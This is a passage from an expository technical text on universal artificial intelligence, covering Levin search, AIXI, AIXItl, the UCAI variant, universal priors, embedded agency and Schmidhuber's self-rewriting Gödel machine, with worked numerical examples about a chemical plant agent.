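An agent that uses $M$ for many inputs spends the time $c_p$ only once, because process A doesn't depend on the input and can continue where it stopped. Process B has to start again for every input. If $p$ is 200 bits long and its time bound is another 50, $d_p$ is about $7 \times 10^{76}$, and even the time for a calculation of a few steps is multiplied by this factor.

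Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, changes Levin search to go through proofs instead of programs. In each round, the method has a budget of $t$ steps, writes down the first $t \cdot 2^{-l}$ characters of each proof of length $l$, and then runs the fastest program that it has proved correct. Chedid derives a total time of $O(l^2)\cdot t_p(x)$, where $t_p(x)$ is the time the fast program $p$ takes on input $x$. This bound has no exponential constant, but its derivation assumes that the search ends while the budget is still at most $t_p(x)$. To write down a whole proof of $l$ characters, the budget must reach $l \cdot 2^l$, which is about $10^{304}$ for a 1,000-bit proof. The bound therefore applies only to inputs on which even $p$ takes that long, and on all other inputs the search still takes time exponential in $l$.

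### Multiplying matrices

Hutter illustrates the theorem with the multiplication of two $n \times n$ matrices. The standard method takes about $2n^3$ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes $c\,n^{2.81}$ steps for some constant $c$. If $M$ is given only the standard method as its $p^*$, it still takes at most $5c\,n^{2.81}$ steps plus the terms with $d_p$ and $c_p$.

According to Hutter, Levin search is unsuitable for matrix multiplication because checking a product takes about as long as computing it. This is true of exact checks, but a randomised check, which multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector, takes only about $n^2$ steps and has a small chance of accepting a wrong product. In general, there is no comparable shortcut for checking expected reward.

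In 2002, Hutter wrote that nobody knew whether a method with about $n^2 \log n$ steps existed. If one did, and had a proof, $M$ would match it up to a factor of 5 and the constants. In November 2026, an AI model from OpenAI answered the question by proving that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Any method needs at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions, so the $n^2 \log n$ method does not exist.

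OpenAI had published a proof of the matching upper bound in October, but it did not give an explicit method. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then gave one that takes $O(n^{9/4+\gamma})$ integer operations for any $\gamma > 0$. Hutter's 2002 theorem already covered such a method, so $M$ was at most five times slower, apart from the constants, even before the method was discovered.

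The constants make this guarantee useless in practice. Even if a 1,000-bit proof were enough for the faster method, $c_p$ would exceed the running time of the standard method for all matrices with fewer than about $10^{103}$ rows. Process C starts by running $p^*$, so on any matrix that a computer can store, $M$ would use the standard method, up to five times more slowly. If $p^*$ is too slow to use, for example because it compares every possible policy for the plant, $M$ has nothing useful to run until it finds a proof.

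### How AI made proofs cheaper

Process A takes this much computation because its search treats all strings of symbols of the same length as equally promising. Hutter suggested in 2002 that better theorem provers could reduce the constants.

AI systems now find proofs that blind search could not. OpenAI's proof of the 9/4 result is 111 pages long and has a version for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Go Check Yourself (2026), in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, rebuilt the Lean version from its 592 modules and ran it through two separate checkers, which accepted all 95,910 declarations. If each module is only one kilobyte, the Lean proof is almost five million bits long. Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist, writes in the blog post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he never expected a lower bound above 2 on the exponent to be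 much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in the field.

Such a search can also be cheap. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI said that finding solutions to ten open problems cost roughly $2,000 in total, at the prices it charges for an existing model. Astra then turned each argument into a Lean proof. The figure covers only the search for solutions, not the cost of training Astra.

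The search is faster when the prover tries likely steps first. *Frontier Search* (Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues) describes a version of Levin search in which any set of prior probabilities can replace the shares $2^{-l(p)}$. Finding a program with probability $\pi$ then takes about $1/\pi$ times the program's running time. The same applies to proofs. Suppose a proof has 100 steps with 1,000 possible choices at each, which gives a blind search $10^{300}$ combinations to try. A prover that picks the right step half the time succeeds about once in $10^{30}$ attempts, and one that picks it 90% of the time succeeds about once in 38,000.

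Reusing earlier work has a similar effect. Chedid describes Ray Solomonoff's 1985 proposal to build new programs from references to stored solutions of older problems. If five references of 8 bits each replace 500 bits of code, the factor in Levin search falls from $2^{500}$ to $2^{40}$. A library of proved theorems shortens new proofs in the same way.

In *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works*, Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026) explain how learned provers can succeed even though proof search is intractable in the worst case. They describe the search as a Markov decision process in which the state consists of the goals still to be proved, an action is the next proof step, and the proof checker is the environment. The expected reward is the probability of completing a proof within a fixed number of calls to the checker. Finding proofs is therefore also a reinforcement learning problem, but trials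 are fast and failed attempts do no harm.

The prover in their analysis estimates, for each possible step, the probability of completing the proof after it, and takes the step with the highest estimate. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable probability, then

$$\text{best possible success rate} - \text{prover's success rate} \le 2\,\varepsilon L$$

where $L$ is the average number of calls the prover makes before it finishes or runs out. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $L = 100$, the prover falls short by at most 0.2. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the bound is 2, which is useless for a probability. Small errors accumulate over the steps of a proof much as they do over the steps of a policy in the simulation lemma, so lemmas that shorten proofs also tighten the bound.

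Estimates can be this accurate because the theorems people want to prove, unlike a random sample of statements, reuse the same definitions and patterns, so a prover can learn from earlier proofs which steps tend to work. The guarantee applies only to the kinds of proof states that the training data cover. The error also shrinks slowly, roughly as $n^{-1/(d+2)}$ with $n$ training labels, where $d$ is the effective number of dimensions along which proof states vary. If $d$ is 10, halving the error takes 4,096 times as many labels. Sonoda and colleagues analyse a simplified prover that never backtracks, and they leave measuring these quantities in real systems to future work. Their theory helps explain why learned provers succeed, but it can't yet predict which theorems a given system will prove.

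A learned prover could take over part of process A without weakening Hutter's theorem much. If A spends half its time checking the prover's suggestions and half working through the blind list, $c_p$ at most doubles. The wait is far shorter whenever the prover finds the proof.

More efficient proof search doesn't supply missing premises about the environment. The 9/4 theorem follows from the axioms of mathematics, but proving the yield of a schedule at 210 degrees also requires premises about the environment.

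No proof can identify the hidden lock's code if the agent knows only how the lock works. But suppose the manual defines the code as the last 20 binary digits of the smallest prime factor of a certain 600-digit number. The premises then determine the code, so a better prover can help. The agent can open the lock on its first attempt if it has enough computation to find the factor.

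## AIXItl: an agent that acts on proved reward claims

To prove how much reward a policy will earn in an unknown environment, an agent needs a precise definition of what it expects from that environment. Hutter's agent AIXI has one because it maximises expected reward under the universal prior. No computer can calculate this expectation exactly, so Hutter also designed AIXItl, which a computer could run in principle. AIXItl collects programs that choose actions and estimate their own future reward. It accepts only programs that it can find a proof never overestimate this reward, and then follows the one with the highest estimate.

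### What AIXI maximises

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* treats each possible environment as a program $q$ that reads the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. A program of $l(q)$ bits gets the weight $2^{-l(q)}$, so every extra bit halves the weight. After a history $h$, AIXI discards the programs that would have printed something else. It then gives each policy $p$ the value

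$$V^{p}_{\xi}(h) = \sum_{q} 2^{-l(q)}\,V^{p}_{q}(h)$$

where $q$ runs over the remaining programs and $V^{p}_{q}(h)$ is the total reward that $p$ would earn from $q$ between now and the horizon. AIXI takes the next action of the policy with the highest value.

Suppose AIXI has learned how the hidden lock works but not its code. A very short program can output the code "left, twenty times", while a typical code takes about 20 bits to specify. AIXI can therefore give the all-left code tens of thousands of times the weight of a typical one, and would try it early. This helps if someone chose a simple pattern for the code, but not if they tossed a coin for each step.

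AIXI ignores computing time. Hutter's example is a message encrypted with a public key that is the product of two large primes. AIXI needs hardly any data to learn to decrypt such messages, because a short program can find the primes by brute force, however long that takes.

### Why AIXItl limits policies and not environments

One way to make AIXI computable is to consider only environment programs that have at most $l$ bits and respond within $t$ steps. Hutter analysed this agent and found it uninteresting in practice. To look 20 steps ahead with two possible actions and two possible responses at each step, it would have to examine $4^{20}$ (about a trillion) futures for each of up to $2^l$ environment programs. In chess, it would outperform brute-force players with computing time $t$, but such players are very poor.

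AIXItl instead limits the programs that choose actions. They can use any method, but can have at most $l$ bits and take at most $t$ steps per cycle (one action and one response). AIXItl runs all of these programs and must decide which to follow. It can't calculate their values exactly, and trying each one in the real environment would take far too many trials. Each program therefore has to output, along with its action, a number that is its claim about the value $V^p_\xi(h)$ of following that program from now on.

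Choosing the highest claim would be useless if programs could claim anything, since a program that always claimed the maximum would win whatever its actions were. Hutter therefore defines a condition called valid approximation. Writing $w_p(h)$ for the claim of program $p$ after history $h$,

$$\mathrm{VA}(p)\ \text{ holds if }\ w_p(h) \le V^{p}_{\xi}(h)\ \text{ for every possible history } h$$

The condition covers histories that $p$ would never have produced, because another program may have chosen the earlier actions. A program that always claims 0 satisfies the condition, since rewards are never negative, but any program with a positive claim outranks it.

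A program can make a higher valid claim by using a model. It picks an environment program that fits the history as its model, calculates the reward it would earn there, and multiplies by that environment's weight. The result is one term of the sum for $V^p_\xi(h)$, so it can't exceed the sum. If one program's model has 100 bits and predicts a reward of 0.8, and another's has 110 bits and predicts 0.9, the first program can claim about 900 times as much as the second. A program can claim more by including more models in its calculation.

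### The nine steps

Besides the limits $l$ and $t$, AIXItl has a limit $l_P$ on the length of proofs. It works as follows:

1. Write down every string of $l_P$ bits and check whether it is a proof of $\mathrm{VA}(p)$ for some program $p$. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard the programs that are longer than $l$ bits.
3. Modify the remaining programs so that any program that takes more than $t$ steps in a cycle stops, claims 0 and outputs an arbitrary action.
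4. Start the first cycle.
5. Run every program on the history so far, continuing from where it stopped in the last cycle. Each one outputs a claim and an action.
6. Select the program with the highest claim.
7. Take that program's action.
8. Receive an observation and a reward from the environment.
9. Start the next cycle at step 5.

All the proving happens in step 1, before the agent acts. A single proof about a program covers everything that could happen later.

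Hutter's optimality theorem applies to any program $p$ that respects the limits $l$ and $t$ and has a proof of $\mathrm{VA}(p)$ within the limit $l_P$. After every history, AIXItl acts on a claim at least as high as that of $p$. Hutter calls an agent with this property "effectively more or equally intelligent" than $p$. The theorem follows from the construction, because $p$ is on the list and AIXItl takes the highest claim on the list.

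The setup takes on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, since there are $2^{l_P}$ strings and checking each takes about $l_P^2$ steps. Each cycle then takes on the order of $2^l \cdot t$ steps. The table assumes that the unspecified constants are 1, each program is limited to a million steps, and the computer performs $10^{18}$ steps per second.

| Program length $l$ | Proof length $l_P$ | Setup | Each cycle |
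|---|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 60 bits | 69 minutes | 1 millisecond |
| 50 bits | 100 bits | 400 million years | 19 minutes |
| 100 bits | 1,000 bits | $3 \times 10^{281}$ years | 40 billion years |

Even the last row allows only programs of about 13 characters. Proofs are normally much longer than programs, because a proof of $\mathrm{VA}(p)$ has to contain the statement $\mathrm{VA}(p)$, which includes $p$. The setup therefore takes far more computation than any realistic number of cycles. Hutter's algorithm for all well-defined problems can remove the factor $2^l$, but it adds an even larger fixed amount of computation. A good theorem prover could again save time by replacing the blind enumeration in step 1, but the theorem would then cover only the programs whose proofs the prover finds.

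### What a proved claim is worth

A valid claim is a lower bound on reward under the universal prior, not in the true environment, so a program with a correct proof can still earn no reward there.

The claims are also not normalized, because the weights of the remaining environment programs don't add up to 1. The total weight shrinks as the history rules programs out. If it has fallen to $2^{-1000}$, a policy with an average reward of 0.8 has a value of $0.8 \times 2^{-1000}$. Every policy's value shrinks by the same factor, so the agent can still compare policies, but a claim alone no longer shows how much reward to expect.

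Dividing by the total weight would restore the normal scale, but to prove a lower bound on the result, the agent would need an upper bound on the total weight. In general, the agent can't tell whether a program that hasn't yet reproduced the history will eventually do so or compute forever. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, note the same difficulty for the closely related Solomonoff prior, which predicts sequences. A computer can approximate its unconditional probabilities from below, but not its conditional ones. Hutter leaves out the division so that lower bounds remain provable.

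The theorem also compares claims, not rewards, and AIXItl can earn less than the claim it acts on. Suppose, ignoring the shrinking scale, that program A proposes heating the plant's reactor today and adding a catalyst tomorrow, and validly claims 0.9. Tomorrow it still proposes the catalyst, but it can verify only a claim of 0.1 in the available time. Program B proposes cooling the reactor and validly claims 0.2, which is exactly what cooling earns. AIXItl heats the reactor, switches to B, cools it and earns 0.2. Every claim was valid, because A's second claim was too low rather than too high.

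A related limitation Hutter lists is that programs must be able to continue strategies other programs have started, which is difficult in the middle of a chess game but easy between games.

A stronger condition on the programs would solve the problem. With a fixed horizon, AIXItl could require each claim to be at most the expected next reward plus the expected value of the same program's next claim. This is the one-step check for certificates, applied to claims. It would exclude A, whose claim falls from 0.9 to 0.1 even though A earns nothing in between. AIXItl switches programs only when the new program's claim is at least as high, so repeated substitution would then show that AIXItl's own expected reward is at least the claim it acts on. The condition would have to cover programs that run out of time, whose claims drop to 0, and proofs that a program meets it would probably be harder to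 find.

### True claims without proofs

If the value of a program $p$ after a given history is strictly greater than some number $w$, a computer can always prove this. It runs all environment programs in parallel, each interacting with $p$. Whenever an environment program has reproduced the history and responded up to the horizon, the computer adds its weighted reward to a running total. The total never falls, because rewards are never negative, and it approaches the value from below. It therefore exceeds $w$ after finitely many steps, and the record of the calculation is then a proof.

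If $w$ equals the value, the total may approach $w$ without reaching it. The calculation also can't prove an upper bound, since programs still running might add to the total later.

$\mathrm{VA}(p)$ is harder to prove because it covers infinitely many histories. Each history might have its own proof even if no single finite proof covers them all. For example, suppose that in cycle $k$ a program checks whether the $k$-th string of symbols proves a contradiction in AIXItl's formal system. If it does, the program claims more than the maximum possible reward. Otherwise it claims 0. If the system is consistent, the program always claims 0 and $\mathrm{VA}(p)$ is true. But a proof of $\mathrm{VA}(p)$ in that system would also prove that the system is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

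Excluding this program does no harm, because another program can choose the same actions and claim 0 without the odd check. Hutter also describes a more general remedy, in which a program verifies each claim as it makes it. The program could run the calculation above for as long as it has time and claim only the total it has reached. $\mathrm{VA}(p)$ then follows from how the program is built, without a separate argument for each history. With enough time, such programs can make claims as close as desired to the best attainable value after any given history. Unprovable truths are thus a smaller obstacle for AIXItl than the time needed to verify a high claim.

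### Good policies that cannot justify themselves

Hutter acknowledges that AIXItl is superior only to programs that can justify their actions with high reward claims. A program might choose excellent actions quickly but take far too long to establish how good they are. He doubts that choosing well and justifying the choice could be entirely separate processes in a sufficiently complex program, but accepts that the justification might not give a bound on expected reward.

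Neural-network policies can choose an action in a fraction of a second, but training them doesn't produce a proof of their expected reward, and certifying them is slow even for small tasks with known dynamics. AIXItl would ignore a network that had no proof, or would follow a worse program if that program had a higher proved claim.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* compares AIXItl's procedure to one aspect of human thinking. People often consider several reactions to a situation, estimate the consequences of each as well as time allows, and choose the one that seems best. AIXItl does something similar, but it requires rigorous proofs and finds them by exhaustive search. Hutter thought this took more computing time than human thought but produced actions that were no worse. If some program within the limits could outperform people and prove its claims, AIXItl would match it, but would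 take longer by an enormous constant factor.

### How closely a computer can approach AIXI

Leike and Hutter later established how far AIXI is from being computable. They distinguish computable functions from functions that are only limit computable. A program for a limit-computable function can keep revising its answer and will approach the right one, but nobody can tell from its output how close it is. They argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, because ordinary computers can't approach anything beyond that.

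AIXI is not computable for any choice of universal machine (the programming language that determines the lengths of the programs). If it were, an environment could compute AIXI's policy and give a reward of 0 as long as AIXI follows it, and a reward of 1 forever after any departure. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, so its estimate of its own future reward would approach 0. But this environment has a fixed positive weight in the prior. Once the estimate fell below that weight, departing from the policy would have a higher expected reward, so the policy would not be AIXI's.

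Under Hutter's standard definition with discounting, AIXI isn't even limit computable. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, which is hard to detect. An agent can avoid this problem by accepting any action within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Another reason is that the standard definition counts only futures in which the interaction never ends, which no finite calculation can confirm. Leike and Hutter replace this definition with a step-by-step one similar to the Bellman equation. With both changes, they get a limit-computable agent that is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal under the universal prior.

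That agent is still not computable in general, since for some universal machines it would have to solve problems as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program halts. The result also implies that AIXItl cannot always find a policy that it can prove is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, although it can prove that a policy is good. If such a proof always existed, a computer could find near-optimal actions by searching for it, which would contradict the result.

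Uncertainty about the environment causes much of the difficulty. If the agent knows the environment's probabilities, the interaction never ends, and the discount weights are computable, then a computer can find a policy within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of optimal.

### Planning with a known model

Planning can be hard even when the agent has a complete and correct model. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent knows every probability, but its observations may leave it uncertain about the current state. The hidden lock is a simple example. *Quantum POMDPs* (Barry, Barry and Aaronson, 2014) explains that the agent can treat its belief about the state as if it were the state. The agent always knows its belief, but there are infinitely many possible beliefs, even with only a few states.

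They define the policy existence problem, which asks whether any policy reaches a given expected reward within a given horizon. The difficulty of this question and related ones depends on the exact setting:

| What the agent knows | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A table of probabilities for finitely many visible states | Which policy is best? | Computable in polynomial time |
| A finite POMDP, with a horizon polynomial in its size | Does any policy reach a given value? | Computable, but PSPACE-complete |
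| A finite POMDP with an infinite horizon, discounted or not | Does any policy exceed a given value? | Undecidable |
| A finite POMDP with an infinite horizon and discounting | Which policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best? | Computable |
| Only that some program can approximate the environment's probabilities from below | Which policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best? | Undecidable in general |

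According to Leike and Hutter, planning for a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete even when the agent's actions only gather information and never change the hidden state. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the problem, and few computer scientists expect them to have a polynomial-time algorithm.

Even finding a good policy can be hard. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, prove that when policies may depend on the history, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the best for every finite-horizon POMDP, unless P = PSPACE. An algorithm can still be both fast and accurate on many problems.

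Planning with visible states can also be hard if the model is a compact description instead of a table with an entry for every state. The plant with 20 gauges, for example, has far too many states for a table. Lusena and colleagues prove that, in general, even near-optimal planning from compact descriptions takes more than polynomial time.

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists whose probability of success exceeds a given threshold. They adapted an earlier result that no algorithm can always determine whether some input makes a random machine with finitely many states accept with more than a given probability. A computer can eventually find a plan that exceeds the threshold, if one exists, by trying longer and longer plans and calculating their chances of success, but the search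 may never end if there is no such plan. Similarly, under the universal prior, a computer can confirm a strict lower bound that is true but may search forever if the bound is false.

The sources disagree about whether the problem of near-optimal policies with discounting is also undecidable. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes it as undecidable, and the abstract of the 1999 paper extends its results to approximation without mentioning an exception. The later version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003), limits the extension to undiscounted rewards.

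The narrower statement must be the right one. Discounting gives the agent a finite effective horizon, which is 459 steps for a discount factor of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01. There are only finitely many ways to behave for 459 steps, so the problem is computable. But even with two actions and no informative observations, there are about $10^{138}$ action sequences, which is too many to evaluate in practice.

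### UCAI, a computable rival

*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) makes AIXI computable without searching for proofs. Its agent, UCAI, considers only environment programs written in a language whose programs always finish their response. Typed lambda calculi, which are the basis of many functional programming languages, have this property. UCAI sets no fixed limit on the programs' length or response time.

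There are still infinitely many environment programs, but the agent doesn't have to run them all before acting. If the ones it has run carry 99.9% of the total weight, the rest can change an expected reward by at most a thousandth of its range. By running more programs, the agent can calculate an action's value to any precision, and the digits it has established never change. Because every program in UCAI is certain to respond, UCAI can get upper bounds as well as lower ones, which AIXItl generally can't.

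Ties remain a problem, since comparing two equal numbers digit by digit never ends. Katayama solves this by changing each program's weight by a tiny random amount, for example by less than one part in $2^{64}$. Accidental ties then have probability zero, so the agent can choose the best action in finite time with probability 1.

Katayama claims that UCAI is more powerful than AIXItl because it covers more environments. But this comparison uses the version of AIXItl that limits the length and response time of *environment* programs, which Hutter considered uninteresting in practice. The proof-based AIXItl limits policies and proofs, and its reward claims refer to the full universal prior. Neither UCAI nor the proof-based AIXItl is simply stronger, because UCAI excludes environments that its language can't express and AIXItl excludes policies whose reward claims have no short proof.

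UCAI also has no fixed limit on the time it takes to choose an action. To look 20 steps ahead with two possible actions per step, it has to consider each environment program's responses to about a million action sequences. Katayama suggests that an agent with a deadline could choose among the actions that are best according to the digits calculated so far, but the chosen action is then no longer guaranteed to be the best.

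### A universal prior that forbids change

UCAI and AIXItl both depend on the prior's weights. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that the choice of universal machine can matter a great deal, although *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXI as depending only slightly on it.

Suppose the plant's agent starts with an ordinary universal prior, under which the old schedule has an expected reward of 0.5 and the new one 0.7. We can build another prior by giving 99.9% of the weight to a punishing environment and 0.1% to the original prior. The punishing environment behaves as the original prior predicts while the agent keeps the old schedule, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from that schedule. The new prior is still universal, because every computable environment keeps a positive weight. The old schedule still has an expected reward of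 0.5, but any policy that immediately departs from it has an expected reward of at most 0.001.

The agent will therefore keep the old schedule. Experience won't correct it, because the punishing environment and the original prior make the same predictions as long as the agent keeps that schedule. A biased prior does less harm to an agent that only predicts, because its predictions don't affect the data it receives.

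AIXItl's proofs do not protect it from this prior. A program that keeps the old schedule can validly claim a much higher expected reward than any program that departs from it at once, so AIXItl would follow correct proofs and never try the new schedule. Every claim that AIXItl proves therefore depends on the choice of universal machine. AIXI with this prior even satisfies Pareto optimality, one of Hutter's optimality criteria, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some.

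### An agent outside its own environment

Both AIXI and AIXItl calculate as if nothing in the environment could change how the agent works. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who only watches the screen and presses buttons. Suppose instead that the agent runs on the plant's own computer, and that running the reactor at 210 degrees would destroy that computer. Program $p$ could then no longer choose actions, but its claim would still be about the reward it would earn if it continued to choose every action.

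This doesn't always make the claim wrong. The universal prior includes environments that ignore the agent's actions once the reactor reaches 210 degrees, and these can produce the same rewards as a plant with a broken controller. With enough evidence for such environments, the agent would avoid the schedule, but it may not get this evidence in time. Hutter gives the example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stops for good, and concludes that a robot needs some built-in ability to survive. AIXItl also has no action that reduces its own computing. It runs every program on its list in each cycle, even if the computer's heat damages the plant.

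A different problem arises when the environment contains another agent of the same kind. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI doesn't consider environments containing another AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in the class it considers. AIXItl avoids this problem because it is computable. Its program is also quite short, since it consists of a fixed procedure and three limits. But a program with only $t$ steps per cycle can't simulate a second AIXItl, which takes up to about $2^l \cdot t$ steps. To claim a high reward that depends on how the second agent responds, the program would have to reason about that agent's behaviour instead of simulating it.

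Wyeth and Hutter examine several attempts to treat the agent as part of its environment. The most direct is joint AIXI, which applies the universal prior to the agent's actions as well as its observations, as if the same rules produced both. They show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never learns to predict reliably even an environment that repeats each action back to it as a reward. These sequences are uncomputable and chosen adversarially for the proof, so joint AIXI might never produce one itself. If the probabilities are rescaled at each step to add up to 1, joint AIXI learns every deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes.

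They consider reflective AIXI more promising. It uses a reflective oracle, the idealised device that AIQI also needs, so that the agent belongs to the same class as the environments it considers. It can then reason about copies of itself without assuming they are impossible. Since some reflective oracles are limit computable, a program can approximate this agent increasingly well. A related agent, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment and plans only one step ahead. Its guarantee requires that the policies it considers include an optimal one.

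Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computation, and Wyeth and Hutter leave open how it would treat an opportunity to improve itself. AIXItl has limited computation, but its procedure is fixed, so it could not replace its exhaustive search for proofs with a faster one, even if it had a proof that the faster search would earn more reward.

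## The Gödel machine: changing one's own program only on proof

Unlike AIXItl, Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own software, including its proof searcher, once it has proved that making the rewrite has a higher expected reward than continuing without it.

### A test that takes a lifetime

If a new schedule for the chemical plant performs poorly, the agent can usually return to the old one after a year. A new program for the agent itself, however, determines everything the agent does from then on. To measure that program's expected reward by trial, the agent would have to run it for the rest of its life. As Schmidhuber points out in *Goedel Machines*, the agent could then test only one program.

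A shorter trial can mislead, because a program may earn more this year by neglecting maintenance that matters in ten years. The new program also controls all later rewrites, so its value depends on programs that don't exist yet. And the agent may be unable to undo the change. Bas Steunebrink, then a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, warned in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (*Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*) that an agent that modifies its own software might disable itself and be unable to recover.

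Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm relied on trials. It stops from time to time to check whether reward has come in faster since each self-modification, and undoes the modifications that fail this check. But it can only measure the reward received so far, and restoring an old program does not reverse damage already done, such as a wrecked plant.

### The machine and its axioms

A Gödel machine has a single life of $T$ steps, and it may not know $T$ in advance. At step $t$, its usual goal is to maximise

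$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Bigl[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\;\Big|\;s, Env\Bigr]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine, including its program and memory, $Env$ is the state of the environment, and $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$. The distribution $\mu$ governs the environment's responses. It may be unknown, but it belongs to a set $M$ of candidates. The designer can choose a different utility function $u$, such as the worst-case reward, as long as a formula can express it.

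The initial program has two parts that run side by side. One interacts with the environment, using any ordinary reinforcement learning method or even AIXItl. The other searches for a replacement program, called *switchprog*, together with a proof that switching to it is worthwhile. The proofs start from axioms that the designer builds into the initial program:

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
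|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How the machine's state changes from one step to the next | The instruction counter goes up by 1 unless the program jumps or the counter overflows |
| Initial state | The contents of memory at the start, including the machine's own program | Bits 7 to 9 are 010 |
| Environment | How the environment may respond to the machine's outputs | The responses follow some computable probability distribution |
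| Reward and utility | Which inputs count as reward, what computation costs, and what the machine should maximise | The total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input is 11 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, probability theory and the handling of strings | The standard axioms of probability |

A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as some programs print their own code. The machine can therefore prove statements about what its own proof searcher will do.

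In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) survey the difficulties facing agents that are part of the environment they act on. Such agents have to reason about themselves, using models small enough to fit inside the world they describe. The Gödel machine can partly do this. AIXI cannot directly represent the destruction of its own computer, whereas a Gödel machine could have axioms about the temperature at which its processor fails. Schmidhuber adds that real hardware makes errors, so the most realistic hardware axioms would be probabilistic.

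### How the machine looks for a proof

The searcher runs short programs called proof techniques, which write proofs. A technique can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or recording part of the machine's current memory as a theorem with a time attached, so it can't write an invalid proof. Recording memory lets the machine use its observations as premises, such as a temperature of 200 degrees that it has just read.

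The searcher divides its time among techniques in proportion to their prior probabilities, as Levin search does among programs. A technique with probability $2^{-20}$ that needs 1,000 steps will finish within about two billion steps of total search, not counting some cleanup between techniques. Hutter's search goes through proofs in order of length, so it can't reach long proofs in practice. The Gödel machine runs techniques instead, and a short technique can generate a very long proof, for instance by looping through a million similar cases.

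The search ends when a technique proves a target theorem, which has the form

$$u\bigl[s(t_1)\oplus(\textit{switchbit}=1),\,Env(t_1)\bigr] \;>\; u\bigl[s(t_1)\oplus(\textit{switchbit}=0),\,Env(t_1)\bigr]$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that one bit of the machine's state, the *switchbit*, takes the given value. The left side is the expected reward if the machine starts *switchprog* at time $t_1$. The right side is the expected reward if it continues with its current program, which would go on searching for other rewrites. The theorem specifies a time because checking and switching take time. If $t_1$ is too close for the machine to act, it ignores the theorem and keeps searching.

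Both expectations include the time spent on searching and switching, whereas Hutter's theorem puts the time for proof search into a constant. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine with a 100-year lifetime that could spend ten years building faster hardware. If it earns no reward during those ten years, it must then earn at least 11% more per year than before to make up the loss.

### The global optimality theorem

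Schmidhuber (2009) argues in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* that a machine that accepts the first rewrite it can justify is not likely to miss a better one. According to the global optimality theorem, if the formal system is consistent, any rewrite that follows from a proved target theorem is globally optimal in the sense that starting it now has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

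The proof considers the machine's two options at time $t_1$, which are to switch or to keep searching. The second option includes every rewrite that the searcher might find later, so the right side of the target theorem already accounts for them. If waiting for one of them were better, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not have proved it.

Suppose the plant has 30 runs left and earns 0.70 per run. The machine finds rewrite A, which earns 0.75 per run but deletes the proof searcher to save computing time. If the machine waited, it would find rewrite B after $y$ runs and earn 0.80 per run from then on. A earns 22.5 in total, and waiting earns $0.70y + 0.80(30-y)$, or $24 - 0.1y$. The target theorem for A is therefore true only if B would take more than 15 runs to find. If A kept the searcher and found B just as soon, switching to A would be better than waiting whenever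 $y$ is above 0.

The same reasoning covers later rewrites, because a proof that switching to A is worthwhile must account for everything A will do, including its changes to itself. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine doesn't need a separate level to supervise its self-improvement, or a further level to supervise that one.

But the theorem adds little to the target theorem, which already compares switching with waiting. A new program can be "globally optimal" in this sense without being the best possible one. In the example, if finding B would take 20 runs, A is globally optimal even though B earns more per run. A slower searcher makes waiting less valuable, so weaker rewrites qualify.

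Assuming that the axioms are consistent is also not enough, because consistent axioms can still be false. If the machine's axioms set the maximum effect of each extra degree at 0.01 when the true maximum is 0.05, they can still be consistent, but the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is beneficial.

The Gödel machine can't switch to a bogus utility function that gives huge rewards, because it would first have to prove that the switch is useful according to its present one. The same requirement also protects a badly chosen utility function. If the designer rewards yield and forgets emissions, the machine has no reason to correct the omission.

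### A faster subroutine

Some rewrites need hardly any premises about the environment. Suppose the machine earns a reward of 1 for each task it solves, and a new task always arrives at once. Each task takes 1,000 steps, of which a sorting subroutine uses 600. A rewrite would replace the subroutine with one that gives the same output in 300 steps. Installing it takes a million steps, during which the machine solves nothing, and the machine has a billion steps left. The proof could go like this:

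1. By the hardware axioms, the old and new subroutines give the same output for every input.
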